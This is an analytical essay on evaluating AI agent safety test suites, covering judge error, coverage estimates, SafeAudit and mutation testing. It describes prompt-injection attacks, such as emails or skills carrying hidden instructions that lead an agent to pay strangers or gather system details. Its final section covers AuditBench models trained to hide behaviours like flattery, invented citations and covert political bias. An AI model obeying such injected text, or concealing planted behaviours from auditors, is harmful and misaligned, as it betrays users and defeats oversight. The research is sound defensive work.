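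The choice matters most for the safest agent. From the same runs, GPT-5.4's failure rate is 2.1 percent per run or 15.2 percent by the "at least one" measure, and in most of the cases where it failed, it failed only once. The "at least one" figure suits a shop worried about an attacker who can send the same email three times, while the rate per run suits a single email. Either figure needs to be reported with the number of runs, because the "at least one" figure can only rise as runs are added.

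An agent can avoid the target risk and still behave unsafely in another way. A separate score from 1 to 5 covered unsafe behavior of any kind, and 14 percent of the cases in which the target risk never occurred scored below 4. Ma and colleagues describe this as a share of traces, meaning runs, but it is a share of cases, and each case's score is the rounded average of its three runs. A case with two runs scored 5 and one scored 1 would average 3.67, round to 4 and not be counted.

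### When the checker is wrong

The model Claude Opus 4.5 judged all these runs. Ma and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 200 runs and found an F1 score of 93.2 percent. It flagged 48 of the 50 runs that humans had labelled unsafe, a sensitivity of 96 percent, and passed 145 of the 150 safe runs, a specificity of 96.7 percent.

This is a good checker, but its errors still distort the unsafe-run rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship:

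reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

| True unsafe-run rate | Rate this checker would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% |
| 2% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 49.7% |
| 90% | 86.7% |

The error is tiny for an agent that is unsafe half the time and serious for one that is nearly always safe. If an agent were unsafe in 2 percent of runs, fewer than four in ten flagged runs would really be unsafe. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs would be indistinguishable from the false alarms, because 30,000 runs would contain about three real failures and 1,000 wrongly flagged runs.

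Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, together with a confidence interval:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The accuracy of the correction is limited by the human-labelled sample it relies on. Five false alarms in 150 safe runs are consistent with a false-alarm rate from 1.4 to 7.6 percent. With a reported rate of 5.2 percent, the true rate could therefore be 4 percent or zero. For an agent this safe, having a person read every flagged run is simpler and more accurate, though it will not find the unsafe runs that the checker missed.

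The denominator of the correction, which is the same quantity as Mohammadi's paired discrimination, also affects the mutation score. If the checker makes errors at the same rates on the original and the mutant, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by this denominator. At 0.93, a 10-point difference is reported as 9.3 points. At 0.18, Mohammadi's result for false promises in replies, it is reported as 1.8 points, and the tester needs roughly 30 times as many runs to detect it. At zero, the difference can't be detected with any number of runs. Checker errors at equal rates therefore tend to hide real kills and lower the score, although a checker that gives random verdicts also adds false kills under a majority rule.

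A checker can produce false kills if its error rates differ between the original agent and the mutant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same correction to two models can bias the comparison if the judge makes different errors on each. The same could happen with an agent and its mutant. Suppose deleting a sentence from the refund agent's instructions makes its replies shorter but no less safe, and the checker wrongly flags 3 percent of the original's runs and 8 percent of the mutant's. With enough runs, that 5-point difference will become statistically significant, and the suite will get credit for a kill. More runs make the problem worse because they increase the tester's confidence in a difference caused only by the checker's errors.

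Bhardwaj recommends using fixed rules as checkers where possible and otherwise averaging several verdicts from the model. Averaging reduces the checker's random errors but not a consistent bias against short replies. To find such a bias, the shop needs human labels for runs of both the original and the mutant. For refunds, it can avoid much of the problem by checking the ledger and the approval log, where reply length makes no difference.

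## Measuring what a suite covers

Even with a reliable checker, a suite can miss a danger because nobody wrote a test for it. Coverage measures are meant to show how much is missing. The tester lists the things worth testing, then calculates the fraction of them that the suite tests. This fraction depends heavily on what the tester chooses to list.

The same suite can have several correct coverage figures, depending on what is counted. The shop's suite, for example, has ten emails that each hide an instruction to send $60 to a stranger. The agent uses all four of its tools to handle these emails, so the suite covers 100 percent of the tools. If outside text can reach the agent in five ways (emails, attachments, web pages, saved notes and order records), the suite covers 20 percent of them, because it uses only emails. If the shop has four safety rules and the emails test one, the suite covers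 25 percent of the rules.

| List | An item counts as covered when | What the figure ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of a risk grid | A variant has that combination of entry point, strategy and harm | Whether the agent ever met the risk |
| Tools and permissions | The agent uses the tool, or tries something on each side of a permission's limit | What the agent used the tool for |
| Paths | A run follows that sequence of actions | The details of each action |
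| Distinct safety rules | A test fails unless the agent follows the rule | Rules that nobody has thought of |

Classifying runs by path can separate runs that are equally safe and group runs that differ in safety, even though paths look like the most detailed list to measure coverage against. An agent that looks up the same order twice has taken a new path but is just as safe. An agent that refunds $60 to the customer takes the same path as one that sends $60 to a stranger, because both read the email, look up the order, make a payment and reply.

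### How full is a risk grid?

The risk grid in *AgentS4D* has 324 cells, one for each combination of entry point, strategy and harm. The benchmark's 328 variants leave some cells empty, because each entry point has 54 cells (six strategies times nine harms) and three entry points have fewer than 54 variants. The variant totals for each entry point also set an upper limit on how many cells are filled.

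| Entry point | Variants | Cells | Most cells the variants could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 55 | 54 | 54 |
| Uploaded file | 85 | 54 | 54 |
| Web page | 69 | 54 | 54 |
| External skill | 52 | 54 | 52 |
| Long-term memory | 37 | 54 | 37 |
| Tool service | 30 | 54 | 30 |
| Total | 328 | 324 | 281 |

The true number of filled cells is lower still, because some cells contain several variants. For skills that covertly ask the agent to gather system details, the reported unsafe rate is 97.53 percent. No fraction with a denominator below 81 rounds to that figure, and each variant ran only 20 times, so this cell must contain at least five variants. At most 277 cells, or 85 percent, are therefore filled, and at least 47 are empty.

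The coverage figure depends on the grid. Every entry point, strategy and harm appears in some variant, so coverage of the 21 separate labels is 100 percent. If the grid used the nine entry points of EvoRiskBench instead of six, it would have 486 cells, and 328 variants could fill at most 67 percent of them. Full coverage is also not always a reasonable target, because some combinations make no sense in an office task. A tester who removes them from the total has to judge which ones are impossible.

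An empty cell matters less if its results are likely to be similar to those of neighboring cells. *AgentS4D* tested this with 32 groups of variants that shared a seed task, a strategy and a harm but used different entry points. Within a group, an agent's unsafe-run rate differed between entry points by 40.6 percentage points on average, which the paper takes as evidence that the entry point matters.

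But each group had only one variant per entry point, and each agent ran each variant once, so a "range" could only be 0 or 100 points. The average is the share of comparisons in which the verdicts differed, 260 of 640, or about 41 percent. If every run had a 68 percent chance of being unsafe regardless of where the risk entered, two runs would still differ about 44 percent of the time.

A difference in a consistent direction is better evidence. In the five groups where the developers could compare a web page with a skill, agents were unsafe in 32 percent of runs with the page and 73 percent with the skill. But those groups came from only two seed tasks, and agents often did not open the web pages. It would be unwise to assume that results for one entry point hold for another, but this experiment does not establish how much the entry point matters.

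### Five measures for agents

Bhardwaj proposes five coverage measures, each between 0 and 1.

| Measure | How the tester calculates it |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tools the agent used, divided by tools available |
| Path | Different sequences of actions seen, divided by an estimate of how many are possible |
| State | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of different situations seen and λ is the number expected |
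| Boundary | Extreme values tried as inputs to the tools, divided by all the extreme values listed |
| Model | Language models tested, divided by models the agent is meant to support |

The overall score is the fifth root of the product of the five measures, so a zero on any measure makes the score zero. Some of these measures depend on choices that are easy to overlook. For example, a suite that finds exactly the expected number of states, λ, gets a state coverage of 63 percent, but the same suite gets 86 percent if the tester halves λ.

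Boundary coverage would help with the refund tool, but its list contains only the smallest and largest values the tool accepts. The $100 approval limit comes from the shop's policy, so the shop would have to add it to the list. The list should also include a refund on each side of the limit, since a suite of only small refunds never tests the permission. For a system of several agents, the list could include the handoffs between them.

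### Estimating how many patterns remain unseen

Tools are easy to count, but nobody has a full list of the paths an agent could take or the ways it could fail. Bhardwaj estimates the total number of paths with Chao1, a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area when they have seen only some of them. If they have seen many species only once, there are probably others they have not seen yet.

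Let d be the number of different patterns seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Then

estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose the shop sorts its unsafe runs into patterns, such as "paid a stranger because of hidden text" or "refunded the wrong one of two similar orders". It finds 40 patterns, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The estimated total is

40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 40 + 12 = 52

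and estimated coverage is 40/52, or 77 percent.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that pattern i occurs λᵢ times on average in a suite of this size, and that the actual count varies randomly around that average (a Poisson distribution). The expected numbers of patterns seen zero times, once and twice are

F₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ)

F₁ = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ)

F₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ² e^(−λᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that F₁² is at most F₀ × 2F₂. Dividing by 2F₂ gives F₀ ≥ F₁²/(2F₂), and replacing F₁ and F₂ with the observed counts gives Chao1. The two sides are equal only if all the patterns are equally common. Some failures are much rarer than others, so 12 probably underestimates the number of unseen patterns, and 77 percent probably overestimates coverage.

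The estimate is also unstable. If only three patterns had been seen twice, rather than six, the estimated total would be 64 and coverage 63 percent. If none had, the formula would divide by zero. Coverage can also fall when the suite improves. If the next test reveals a 41st pattern, the number seen once rises to 13, the estimated total rises to about 55, and coverage drops from 77 to 74 percent. A team that rewards rising coverage would therefore penalize a useful discovery. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall this way.

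### The chance that the next test finds something new

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the same ecological approach to fuzzing. It estimates the chance that the next generated input will reveal something new with a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime code-breaking:

chance of something new = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of tests so far. Suppose the shop found its 40 patterns in 400 tests, each of which either was safe or showed one pattern. Twelve tests showed a pattern that no other test showed. If any of those 12 had run last, it would have revealed a new pattern. The shop can therefore estimate the chance that test 401 will reveal a new pattern at about 12/400, or 3 percent.

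This fits with the Chao1 result. Almost a quarter of the patterns may be missing, but they are rare, so each extra test has only a small chance of finding one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extend the estimate to future tests. Another 400 tests would lower that chance to about 1 percent, which helps the shop decide whether to pay for them.

The estimate is useful even if no test has failed. If the tester counts every kind of behavior, safe or unsafe, the first unsafe run would count as new behavior. The chance that the next test will reveal an error is therefore at most the chance that it will show anything new.

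*STADS* limits this claim to errors "in the fuzzer's search space", and the same limit applies to Chao1. Both formulas use only the patterns the generator has already produced, and assume that future tests will come from the same source. If the shop's generator writes only hostile emails, it will eventually stop finding new patterns. The Chao1 estimate of coverage will then be near 100 percent, and the chance of finding something new will be near zero. The agent might still confuse two similar orders, but tests made only of hostile emails would not show it.

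The formulas also assume that each test is an independent draw. SIRAJ breaks this assumption by design, because it shows its model the cases it has already written so that it avoids repeats. More patterns then appear only once, and both formulas will tend to give higher estimates of what remains to be found than they would for a plain random generator. They are therefore better suited to a generator that runs unchanged than to one that adapts.

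### SafeAudit: counting the rules a benchmark teaches

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeAudit, a system that treats two unsafe cases as different only if preventing them takes different safety rules. Ten differently worded emails would count as one case if the agent fails on all of them because it lacks the rule "do not obey instructions in customer emails".

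SafeAudit first turns an existing benchmark into rules. A language model reads each case and writes a "MUST" or "MUST NOT" rule that should prevent the failure. A program repeatedly picks the rule that makes the most remaining cases safe, and a person removes redundant rules. This left between 7 and 20 rules for each environment (a set of tools and tasks, such as email or travel booking).

A language model then writes new cases in two stages. It lists 25 sequences of tool calls, each with a point where something could go wrong, and turns each sequence into 20 concrete cases, for 500 in all. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward financial results to "the billing head". A search finds both an employee and an outside contractor with that title, and the agent sends the documents to the first result. Most of the cases do not need a malicious user.

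Finally, SafeAudit adds the benchmark's rules to the agent's instructions and runs the new cases. In the paper's pseudocode, it tries the rules one at a time and drops a case as soon as the agent handles it safely. The result is

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after every rule / all new cases

Chen and colleagues tested four environments from each of three benchmarks: Agent-SafetyBench (everyday tasks), AgentHarm (harmful requests), and ToolSafety (misuse of outside services). They compared SafeAudit with SIRAJ, which they adapted to start from categories of harm, and with DirectGen, which simply prompts a model for ways the agent could fail. Each method generated about 500 cases per environment. The table shows averages of the reported rates.

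| Cases and benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAudit, Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| SafeAudit, AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| SafeAudit, ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |
| SafeAudit, all 12 environments | 45% | 30% | 19% |
| SIRAJ, all 12 environments | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| DirectGen, all 12 environments | 23% | 9% | 8% |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of 36 comparisons. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20 percent of unsafe patterns uncovered. This is true of the overall average, but only 19 of the 36 SafeAudit rates were above 20 percent, and every AgentHarm rate was below 20 percent.

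The percentage is also a share of the cases SafeAudit generated, not of all unsafe patterns. If five of its 25 sequences defeated every rule, the rate would be 20 percent whether they revealed five different gaps or the same gap five times. The sample is also heavily skewed toward patterns that are hard to block, because the model is prompted to "maximize rule resistance" and discard patterns that simple rules would block. With GPT-4o-mini, the average rate on the same benchmarks ranged from 23 to 45 percent, depending on what generated the cases.

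### A gap in the benchmark or an agent that ignores its rules?

A case can stay unsafe because the benchmark has a gap and the agent could not learn the relevant rule from it. It can also stay unsafe without such a gap, because the agent had the right rule but did not follow it or failed to see that it applied.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the uncovered rate depends heavily on the agent. They ran five newer models on Agent-SafetyBench environments. In the email environment, 9.8 percent of cases stayed unsafe with GPT-5 and 45 percent with Qwen3-32B. If the rate measured only the benchmark's gaps, it should not vary this much between agents. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate partly to its better ability to apply the rules to new cases, which implies that the uncovered rate also measures how well an agent uses rules.

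SafeAudit also checked whether the surviving cases were new. A language model labelled each case by how the error arose, at what stage, and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's surviving cases had a combination of labels that the benchmark lacked. In one, for example, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but copied the payment link from a different one. On ToolSafety, however, only about 40 to 55 percent were new. The rest matched combinations already in the benchmark, so the agent's failure to apply a rule is at least as likely to explain them as a missing rule.

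Other checks were more reassuring. The rules reduced success on harmless tasks by an average of only five points, so they did not make the agents refuse everything. With GPT-4.1 as the checker instead, SafeAudit still produced more surviving cases than the baseline in all four environments tested, although the gap in the email environment shrank from 25 to 12 points.

The procedure can also overstate or understate coverage. With 12 rules, a case gets 12 chances to produce a safe run. If the agent behaves unsafely 90 percent of the time regardless of the rule, the case will survive all 12 only 28 percent of the time, so SafeAudit will usually count it as covered. If SafeAudit tries the rules one at a time, a case that needs two rules together will survive even if both came from the benchmark.

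A further step would separate the two explanations. For each surviving case, the tester could write a rule aimed at exactly that failure and run the case again, several times:

- If the agent is still unsafe, it probably can't or won't follow the rule, and the case is no evidence of a gap.
- If the new rule works, the tester should try a clearer wording of the old rules, and count a gap only if those still fail.

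The tester would then count the new rules rather than the cases. Suppose a benchmark for the refund agent yields 12 rules, and the agent still acts unsafely in 100 new cases with those rules in place. Forty of these cases remain unsafe even with a rule written for each, and three new rules fix the other 60. The benchmark yielded 12 of the 15 rules now known, or 80 percent coverage. A team that can enforce a rule in code should do so for this test, since the result then doesn't depend on whether the agent obeys the rule.

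As it stands, SafeAudit is a good way to find cases that a set of written rules does not prevent, but its uncovered rate is a much less reliable measure of how complete a benchmark is.

### Why full coverage does not imply detection

Coverage shows what a suite tried, but a suite can try everything on the list and still miss a fault. The shop's email suite and mixed suite both make the agent use all four tools, so both have 100 percent tool coverage, but the email suite caught one of the four planted faults and the mixed suite caught three. A test where every refund is $60 can't detect that the approval rule was deleted, because refunds of that size don't need approval.

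Bhardwaj states that a suite with higher coverage on all five measures will, on average, detect at least as many faults, and cites the paper's experiments as support. But the paper reports neither coverage values nor numbers of faults found for those experiments, so it leaves the claim untested for agents.

A small study of mining drones shows how much the choice of situations can matter. Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, planted five faults in a simulated drone's flight software and tested each in ten situations chosen at random and ten chosen for high risk, such as dark, narrow tunnels. The random situations exposed a fault in 12 of 50 runs, and the high-risk ones in 48 of 50. The two sets would have scored about the same on a count of situations tested.

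Proma reports these results as mutation scores of 24 and 96 percent. Under the usual definition, where one detection is enough to kill a mutant, the scores would be 80 and 100 percent, a much smaller difference. Proma does not report running the unmodified software in the risky situations, so some detections may be crashes that would have happened without the mutations.

Coverage of cells, tools and paths also does not depend on the checker. If the shop had 100 percent coverage on all three and then switched to a checker that passes every run, the figures would not change, but the suite would detect no failures.

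## Scoring a suite by planting faults in the agent

Coverage figures need no failures, which makes them cheap and also limits what they can tell a tester. To learn whether a suite would notice a failure, the tester has to cause one deliberately. For the refund agent, the procedure is:

1. Run the suite on the unmodified agent several times and record the result of each test.
2. Copy the agent and plant one fault in the copy, such as a deleted approval rule.
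3. Confirm, with tests from outside the suite, that the fault changes what the copy does.
4. Run the suite on the copy and compare the two sets of results test by test, allowing for random variation.
5. Repeat with other faults, and divide the number of killed mutants by the number that passed the check in step 3.

The check in step 3 is easy to skip, but it matters because a planted fault may have no effect. If code in the harness also blocks unapproved refunds, deleting the rule from the instructions may leave the ledger unchanged, and missing that fault should not lower the suite's score.

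### Which faults to plant

Bhardwaj defines 12 operators for agents, Kahani and Bagherzadeh define 14, and Yadav plants seven faults. Many overlap, so the table groups them by the part of the agent they change. The examples assume the shop has split the work between an enquiries agent, which only answers questions, and a refunds agent.

| Part changed | Faults | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
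| Instructions | Delete, invert, reword or reorder a rule; add irrelevant text; clear an agent's instructions or swap them with another agent's | "Needs approval" becomes "does not need approval" |
| Tools | Remove or rename a tool; rename one of its inputs; reorder the list; describe a tool misleadingly; make it return errors; connect an agent to the wrong tool | The order lookup returns an error |
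| Permissions | Allow a forbidden tool; forbid an allowed one; delete a restriction | The enquiries agent can issue refunds |
| Hand-offs | Remove, redirect, reverse or add a hand-off; remove an agent; send every case to a human | Refund claims go to the enquiries agent |
| Model | Switch to another model or an older version | A cheaper model handles refunds |
| Context | Cut the policy or the conversation short; shuffle documents or add irrelevant ones | The approval rule drops out of a long session |

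Some of these changes, such as replacing "summarize" with "condense" or reordering the list of tools, should not affect how a good agent behaves, so the suite should not lose points when such a mutant survives. Switching to a different model might even make the agent safer. For a safety score, the shop should choose faults that make an unsafe action possible or more likely. It should also report the score for each type of fault, because a high score on easy faults can hide a low score on the faults that matter.

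### Why ordinary tests miss a lifted restriction

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested ten workflows built with OpenAI's agent toolkit, with 49 agents and 47 tools in total. One is an airline help desk, where a triage agent passes customers to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. For each workflow, they listed what a thorough tester would try: reaching every agent, using every permitted tool, making every hand-off, and asking each agent to use each tool it is forbidden to use. A language model then wrote one prompt for each of the 403 items, 248 of which concern forbidden tools.

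The 14 operators produced 1,873 mutants. A cap on the number per operator reduced these to 1,084, and testing them took 29,601 runs with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted kills in three ways:

- **Structure:** the mutant uses different tools, makes different hand-offs or runs into different restrictions.
- **Outcome:** the mutant refuses a task that the original completed, or the reverse, or its sequence of steps changes.
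- **Safety:** the mutant succeeds in calling a tool that the original forbids.

They compared the full suite of 403 prompts with three smaller suites meant to imitate common practice. The table shows the share of killable mutants that each suite killed.

| Suite | Contents | Structure | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | Items within two hand-offs of the first agent, plus the permitted tools of the agents there | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
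| Task success | One prompt to reach each agent and one for a permitted tool, if it has any | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | A tenth of all items | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Full | All 403 items | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best ordinary suite missed 28 percent of the structural faults and 44 percent of those that let an agent make a forbidden call. Permission faults are harder to catch because a test may give the agent no reason to use the forbidden tool. Suppose the shop's enquiries agent gains access to the refund tool by mistake. The original and the mutant both answer a question about the returns policy correctly, and both pass a refund request to the refunds agent. A test exposes the fault only if it gives the enquiries agent a reason to issue a refund itself, such as a customer saying, "You've already found my order, so just send me the $60 yourself."

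Taking a permission away is much easier to notice, because some ordinary task stops working. The outcome scores for individual operators follow this pattern.

| Fault | Quick checks | Task success | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loses a permitted tool | 100% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Permitted tool becomes forbidden | 96.8% | 65.1% | 61.9% |
| Tool returns errors or malformed data | 72.6% | 25.8% | 11.3% |
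| Forbidden tool becomes permitted | 61.6% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| Agent's instructions cleared | 37.8% | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| Restriction deleted | 28.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |

The ordinary suites still caught many lifted restrictions, partly by chance, because the agents sometimes used a newly permitted tool without being pushed to. A more careful model would do this less often, so the suites would catch fewer of them.

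The safety scores also combine two kinds of fault that differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. Of the 177 mutants that made a forbidden call, 116 had a restriction changed into a permission. In the other 61, an agent's link to a permitted tool led to a forbidden one instead, so an ordinary task could trigger the forbidden call. The quick checks killed about 99 of the 177 mutants. If those included all 61 with misdirected links, the checks killed only about 38 of the 116 with lifted restrictions, or 33 percent.

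### What the perfect score means

The full suite scores 100 percent by construction, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a mutant as killable only if the suite kills it. Under the structural criterion, the suite's 403 prompts failed to kill 101 of the 1,084 mutants. Some of those may be equivalent to the original agent, while others may be real faults that the prompts didn't expose. If all 101 were real faults, the full suite would score 91 percent and the quick checks 65 percent.

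The full suite is also much larger than the others. It is at least four times the size of the task-success suite, which has at most two prompts per agent, or 98 in total. Without a comparison at equal size, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from testing forbidden tools and how much from running more tests. The scores by operator suggest the choice of tests matters, since the quick checks caught every removed tool but few deleted restrictions.

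The low scores for deleted restrictions are hard to interpret because the paper describes that operator in two ways. In the introduction and results, deleting a restriction gives an agent a new power, such as letting the question-answering agent change a passenger's seat. In the method section, the tool stays unavailable after the deletion because the agent also needs explicit permission to use it. The counts fit the method section's description, since none of the 126 deleted restrictions counted as producing a forbidden call, compared with 116 of the 126 restrictions that became permissions. The fault that was hardest to detect may therefore have been harmless, and the operator that turns a restriction into a permission is a better guide to the danger.

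### Faults that look easy to catch on paper

In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) found a similar gap between missing abilities and weak boundaries. They wrote 25 faults for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare, under American or Vietnamese rules, and planted them in the agents' instructions. Three language models then generated 180 test suites in total, each with 30 scenarios. The ranges below cover all three models.

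| Planted fault | How often a suite exposed it |
|---|---|
| A required rule is missing | 95–98% |
| A threshold is wrong, such as $15,000 instead of $10,000 | 57–72% |
| A calculation is wrong | 38–43% |
| The agent exceeds its role | 18–35% |
| The agent is vulnerable to manipulation | 17–28% |

These are not mutation scores. Each agent carried five faults at once, and Luong and Sanyal did not run an unmodified agent for comparison, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to the planted faults. An audit also found that seven of the 25 faults misstated the rules they were based on.

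The study is more useful as evidence against judging a suite by reading it. Before the scenarios were run, a language model predicted which faults each suite should expose. For vulnerability to manipulation, it predicted detection rates of 30 to 70 percent, depending on the generator, but the suites achieved only 17 to 28 percent. In a later check on American insurance, predictions matched results 53.6 percent of the time, slightly less than the 54.9 percent expected by chance. Two runs of the same suites agreed 91.7 percent of the time, so random variation explains little of the mismatch. A financial expert reviewed 50 of the original predictions and rejected seven, typically because the scenario mentioned the right subject but did not force a faulty agent to act differently from a sound one.

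A fault can also change what the agent does without changing anything the checker reads. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in four customer-service agents and judged the results from the conversation alone. On average, its tests killed 28 of 32 mutants with a faulty rule but only 17 of 29 with a faulty tool. In the retail agent, the kill rate for faulty tools was 43 percent. That agent often worked out the correct value from context, or noticed that the tool was wrong and transferred the customer to a person.

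These rates favor the tests, because Lin and colleagues planted faults only in rules and tools that a test already used, and chose faults that would show in the conversation. They note that this method could not detect a tool that silently changed a refund amount. The refund shop's checker would catch that change, provided the checker compares the ledger with the order.

### The ceiling on a suite's average

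A tester who looks only at the average can miss a fault even when the suite includes the right test for it. Yadav planted seven faults in an airline agent and compared a hand-written suite of 50 tasks with a generated suite of 90. To generate the second suite, a model extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote an ordinary case, an edge case and a deliberately awkward case for each. Both suites measure whether the agent completes tasks correctly, which includes following the policy.

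Yadav decided in advance that a suite would count as detecting a fault if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. By this rule, the hand-written suite detected none of the seven faults and the generated suite detected one.

Much of this result follows from the limit b/N introduced earlier, which takes only a few steps to derive. For test i of N, let xᵢ be 1 if the original agent passes and 0 if it fails, and let yᵢ be the same for the mutant. The fall in the pass rate is

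fall = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

Now separate the tests that touch the fault from the rest. A test that the original failed can't contribute to the fall, and a test that it passed can contribute at most 1. If the original passed b of the tests that touch the fault, those tests can lower the pass rate by at most

ceiling = b/N

Anything beyond that has to come from tests that supposedly have nothing to do with the fault.

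The removed tool cancels reservations. Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks involve cancellation, and the original agent passed three of them, so removing the tool could lower the pass rate by at most 6 points (3/50), which is below the 10-point threshold. All three tasks did fail. But the mutant happened to pass five more of the other 43 tasks than the original did, so the total rose from 25 to 27 and the agent appeared slightly better without the tool.

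The table gives the ceiling and the observed fall for each fault, in percentage points. A negative fall is a rise, and a dash means Yadav gives no ceiling for that suite.

| Fault | Hand-written: ceiling | Hand-written: fall | Generated: ceiling | Generated: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour cancellation clause deleted | 4 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| "Cannot" changed to "can" in one rule | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
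| Cancellation tool removed | 6 | −4 | 9 | 8 |
| Tool input renamed | – | 12 | – | 10 |
| Every case transferred to a human | 10 | −2 | 10 | 14 (detected) |
| Policy cut to its first 40% | – | 14 | 49 | 2 |
| Conversation cut to its last four turns | – | −8 | – | −4 |

Of the five faults with a known ceiling on their effect, four could not have lowered the pass rate by more than the threshold through the tests that touch them. But the ceiling does not explain every miss. Cutting the policy could have lowered the generated suite's pass rate by 49 points but lowered it by only 2. The hand-written suite's pass rate fell by 12 and 14 points for two faults, but each test ran only once, and the confidence intervals were too wide to exclude zero.

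Adding unrelated tests makes the problem worse. If the airline doubled its hand-written suite without adding any cancellation tests, the most that removing the tool could change the score would drop from 6 points to 3. The same applies to an unsafe-run rate. If only six variants in a suite of 200 involve the approval rule, deleting the rule can raise the rate by no more than 3 points, even if the agent then makes an unapproved payment in all six.

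This also explains why Yadav's results look much worse than those of Kahani and Bagherzadeh, who count a kill when a single test gives a different result. A tester should calculate the ceiling before relying on an average.

### Scoring only the tests that touch the fault

Yadav addresses this by scoring each cell separately, where a cell is a group of tests that exercise the same requirement or tool. With the tool removed, the pass rate falls by 43 percentage points (3/7) on the hand-written cancellation tasks and by 67 points (8/12) on the generated ones. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, so scoring by cell detects a fault that did not show in the average.

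The size of the effect is less certain. Yadav later ran the seven hand-written tasks three more times each. The mutant passed none of the 21 runs, but the original agent passed only three, all on the same task, so two of the original's three earlier passes had been lucky. A test that the original usually fails can do little to show that a mutant is worse. With just one task that the original reliably passes, the ceiling is 1/50, or 2 points, and the fall within the cell is 1/7, or 14 points.

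Scoring by cell also separates damage from accidental improvement. When Yadav deleted the clause about cancelling within 24 hours, the agent scored 31 points higher on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved it, because the original agent had applied the clause too strictly and refused valid requests. Mutation testing counts this as a kill because the results changed, but a team deciding whether to release the agent needs to know that the change was an improvement.

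Cells work only when the tester can tell which tests a fault will affect. The instruction to transfer every case to a human raised the share of hand-written airline conversations with a transfer from 36 to 84 percent, although few tasks mention transfers. In a repeat with a retail agent, no task in either suite was traceable to the fault, so the fault's ceiling was zero. The pass rate on the hand-written suite still fell by 17 points, because the list of affected tests was wrong, not the arithmetic. A fault that cuts conversations short is also hard to trace to particular tests, because it can affect any long conversation.

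For such faults, Yadav suggests grouping tests by what the original agent did in them, such as whether it transferred the customer, but did not test this. The measured fall also depends on the checker. On the generated airline tasks, when the agent transferred everyone, a check of the final database recorded a fall of 7 points, while a model that read the conversations recorded 22. An agent that does nothing passes the database check whenever the right answer is to leave a booking alone.

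A planted fault is also easier to score by cell than an accidental one, because the tester knows where it is. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the shop has to check every cell, and making that many comparisons raises the risk of false alarms.

Yadav describes the work as a pilot. Each operator appears once in the airline agent, each test ran once per version, and the retail repeat covers only two faults. The same model, GPT-5.6-luna, acted as the agent, the simulated customer and the judge, so all three could share a blind spot. Yadav also devised the scoring by cell after seeing the first results. These limits don't affect the ceiling, which follows from arithmetic, but the detection counts could easily change in a larger study. Such a study would be affordable, since the airline experiment needed 1,120 conversations and cost $3.17.

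### Planting a behavior in the model itself

Except for those that replace the model, these operators change the software and text around it. Researchers can also plant a fault in the model itself by training it to behave badly in some situations, then ask an auditor who doesn't know the behavior to find it. This scores the auditor and its tools, much as an agent mutant scores a test suite. The auditor's job is harder than the suite's because the auditor must describe the fault and usually has no original model for comparison.

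Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behavior. The models often disclosed the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, also in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

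The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model that had a hidden behavior, made ten guesses about what the behavior was, and succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. That tool has another model write many openings for a piece of text and shows the auditor how the audited model continues them.

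The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents. It succeeded in only 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tried a new auditing tool only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate how well it works.

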